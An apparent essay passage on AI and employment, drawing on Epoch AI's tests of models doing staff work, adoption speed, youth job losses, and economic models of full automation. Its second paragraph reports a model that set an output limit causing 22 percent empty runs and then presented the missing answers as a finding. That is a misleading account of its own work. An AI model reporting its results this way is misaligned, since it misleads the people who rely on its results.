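Other evidence suggests that training time is the wrong thing to measure. The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements for a human employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

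The failures were often errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer had made a clean, simple one.

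In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six newer models also failed to meet the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82 percent.

Hong and colleagues found that AI models did well on clearly defined tasks and worse on open-ended ones. The models were better at research mathematics than at designing clear charts, although chart design takes far less training. A projection that exempted tasks for being open-ended, rather than for requiring a lot of training, might exempt quite different occupations.

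Epoch's staff work mainly at computers, so their jobs should be easier for AI to do than most jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But he points out that for most workers, using a computer is only one task among many, so the first condition still seems to hold for nearly all occupations.

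The historical pattern could fail abruptly. Work that meets 65 or 82 percent of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, so the employer may save little labor. Once the output is good enough to use unchecked, the employer can hand the whole task to AI. Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If many tasks are just below the threshold, a modest improvement in AI could push them all past it at once, and earlier employment data would have given little warning.

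### How fast AI could spread

Slow adoption gave earlier workers time to leave. Judging by the openings BLS expects, a little over 9 percent of bookkeeping clerks leave the occupation each year. If employers stopped hiring, the number of clerks would halve in about seven years without any dismissals. If a technology halved the need for clerks in three years, about a quarter would have left on their own by then, and employers would have to dismiss a third of those who remained.

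AI could spread faster than the elevator or the automatic telephone exchange because many workers can use it on the computers they already have and its price is falling quickly. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. The projected price decline of 14 percent a year therefore looks much too slow. If prices halved every year, they would reach the level projected for the end of the decade in a little over two years.

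The best models are still too expensive for some work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude Fable 5.2 costs too much to use for many tasks. They expect AI's impact to become even more uneven across the economy as models improve.

Firms may also take years to reorganize. In discussing the projection, the economist Katharine Abraham compared AI to the electrification of factories, which required large investments and took a long time to affect work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials, 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, and generally less in studies of ordinary adoption. Individuals often became more productive while their companies stayed organized much as before.

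These obstacles apply less to a new firm, which has no old organization to change. If new firms with few employees took customers from established ones, AI could replace jobs without the established firms ever adopting it successfully.

AI will probably spread faster than most technologies in the historical record, though more slowly than its capabilities improve. If employers need to cut jobs faster than workers leave, they will have to dismiss more people, so a rise in dismissals is the sign to look for. So far, the decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations has come from reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

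### Why young workers may be losing out first

In the census data from 1910 onward, the largest losses in exposed occupations were among older workers. Since 2022, the clearest losses have been among people under 30. Schmidt and colleagues expected the opposite from AI, because they thought younger workers could learn new skills more easily and had more reason to do so.

The difference may partly reflect timing. The census comparisons cover ten or twenty years, while the data on chatbots cover less than four. A hiring freeze affects young people at once, and older workers may lose their jobs later, when firms reorganize. If so, the pattern will become more like the historical one.

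A more worrying explanation follows from the p(1 − p) calculation. In the historical data, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure concentration was associated with about 15 points more employment growth over ten years among workers who were 16 to 25 at the start of the decade, compared with about 7 points for older groups. The researchers suggest that young workers gained the most from moving to the tasks that machines had left. If AI leaves fewer such tasks, young workers could lose more of this benefit than older workers.

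AI may also be taking over what young workers know best. Restrepo (2025), in *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, notes that earlier computers could automate only routine work, for which programmers could write out the rules. He argues that AI can also acquire tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain it. Experienced workers have more of this knowledge, which may have protected them so far. A decline that spread from people in their twenties to people in their forties would suggest this protection was ending.

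### Whether new work will need people

New products have created work for people partly because machines could not do the new tasks. Kerr gives the smartphone as an example. In the mid-2000s, observers might have guessed its use for payments and navigation, but few would have predicted that its largest effect on work would be ride-hailing. Kerr would have bet on the freelancing website Upwork. By November 2025, the ride-hailing company Uber was worth about $208 billion and Upwork $2.1 billion.

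This example supports the optimistic view that nobody can list the jobs a technology will create. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues knew of no academic work that systematically tried to predict new occupations, so the lack of a convincing list is weak evidence that no new occupations will appear. They also found that demand on freelance websites for skills that AI easily replaces, such as writing and translation, had fallen by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for AI-related work had grown.

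Ride-hailing created millions of driving jobs only because cars could not drive themselves. If self-driving cars had come first, the same app would have needed few drivers. Similarly, any new kind of cognitive work could need few people if general-purpose AI came first, since the AI might be able to do a new task as soon as someone thought of it.

New work may also arrive too slowly to help the people who need it. Restrepo estimates that computer-driven automation took over 15 percent of the average American worker's tasks between 1980 and 2016, and 25 percent for workers without a college education. He finds that new work did little to offset the resulting changes in wages, even though the Census Bureau kept adding job titles during those years.

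If new work stopped needing people, new products would still appear and their sales would grow, but the share of workers in recently added job titles would fall. Researchers could see this decline sooner in job advertisements than in the census index of titles.

### Where displaced workers could go

Other occupations have absorbed very large losses in the past. If exposed occupations employ a share s of workers and lose a fraction x of their jobs, then to keep total employment the same, the other occupations must grow by

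s × x ÷ (1 − s)

Telephone operators were about 2 percent of working women in 1920. If 60 percent of them had lost their jobs at once, other occupations would have had to employ about 1.2 percent more women to absorb them. The decline of farming required a far larger shift. Farmers and farm laborers made up about 40 percent of workers in 1880, and at their average rate of decline, they lost a quarter of that share in a decade, so the share of workers in other occupations had to grow by about 17 percent.

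AI could require a shift of similar size. If half of all workers were in exposed occupations and those occupations lost a fifth of their jobs, the other occupations would have to grow by 20 percent to make up the loss. The history of farming suggests that an economy can manage this in a decade or so.

Former farm workers took factory and office jobs that a tractor could not do. Many of the young women who might have become telephone operators became typists or secretaries instead, but the same AI systems could now do much of both jobs. People leaving cognitive work would have to move mainly into manual work or work that involves dealing with people. Even if they found jobs there, they might push down pay. Restrepo estimates that such moves spread about half of the direct wage effect of computer automation to other groups of workers.

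Kerr doubts that manual work will stay protected from automation. In Michael Webb's patent scores, robots mainly affect the lower half of the pay scale, software the middle, and AI the top, with AI's effect peaking near the 90th percentile. Schmidt and colleagues' projection resembles the AI part of this pattern. Kerr agrees with the projection if AI stays purely cognitive and separate from robotics, but companies are investing heavily in combining the two. A self-driving car, for instance, needs AI to handle the unexpected situations that a human driver would. Once AI and robotics develop together, he says, "all bets are off" about which occupations face the greatest threat.

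Progress with robots has been harder to turn into a business. In 2024, Steve Ells, the founder of the restaurant chain Chipotle, opened a restaurant called Kernel in New York. A robot arm handled much of the food, and customers ordered by app. Ells planned to run it with three people instead of the usual ten or more, but the venture failed. This is only one case, but it shows that automating most of the tasks in a workplace doesn't guarantee that other businesses will do the same.

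Robots would also make the projection's relative figures harder to interpret. If robots exposed manual jobs to automation as much as AI exposes office jobs, the projected gap between the two groups would shrink towards zero, even though workers in both would be worse off and have fewer jobs to move into.

The best sign that other occupations were no longer absorbing workers would be a falling employment rate across a whole age group, including people who had never held an exposed job. Pay in less exposed jobs, such as restaurant work, might fall first as more people competed for them.

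### Economies in which AI can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what would happen if all four conditions failed. In his model, AI can do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work might include producing energy and delivering goods, while supplementary work might include hospitality, the arts and customer support.

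In his model, AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. If one kind of bottleneck work were left entirely to people, it would hold back the rest of the economy, and its value would rise until employers found automating it worth the computing power. People might still do some supplementary work that nobody had bothered to automate.

People would still earn wages, but the cost of computing would cap them. If AI could do an hour of bookkeeping with $15 worth of computing, no employer would pay a clerk more than $15 for that hour. Because wages would stop rising while the economy kept growing, labor's share of national income would fall towards zero. For example, if total income rose from 100 to 1,000 while total wages rose from 60 to 80, labor's share would fall from 60 to 8 percent.

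In Restrepo's model, total wages are no lower than before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would take jobs in the AI economy only if these paid at least as well overall. Some occupations could still be worse off, and the argument fails if the group also needs land or energy that AI companies can outbid them for.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached a less reassuring result in a 2024 paper. In their model, wages collapse once machines can do every task that people can do. Wages can also fall earlier if automation advances faster than investment. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can keep rising indefinitely. Their disagreement with Restrepo about total wages matters for policy, but both models imply that the historical pattern depends on machines being unable to do some necessary work.

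Restrepo describes two ways to reach full automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, and wages change gradually. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, they automate each task as soon as they can. A group of workers then sees its wages drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task they could do, because they have no other task to move to.

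It is unclear which case is closer to reality. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the world's computers equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Stewart reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon be running if they used cheap models. That is at least 20,000 times as many, because Restrepo assumes that AI needs as much computing as a brain, while Stewart counts agents that may be much less capable than a person.

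Any shortage of computing power may also be brief. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If that continued for five years, quarterly additions would grow about a hundredfold.

In Restrepo's model, everyone who wants to work has a job at every stage, because wages adjust. The number of bookkeepers could therefore stay the same while their pay fell to the cost of the computing that could replace them. Researchers who tested only head counts would conclude that the historical pattern had held. Recent census surveys also record earnings, so researchers can test exposure scores against pay as well as employment.
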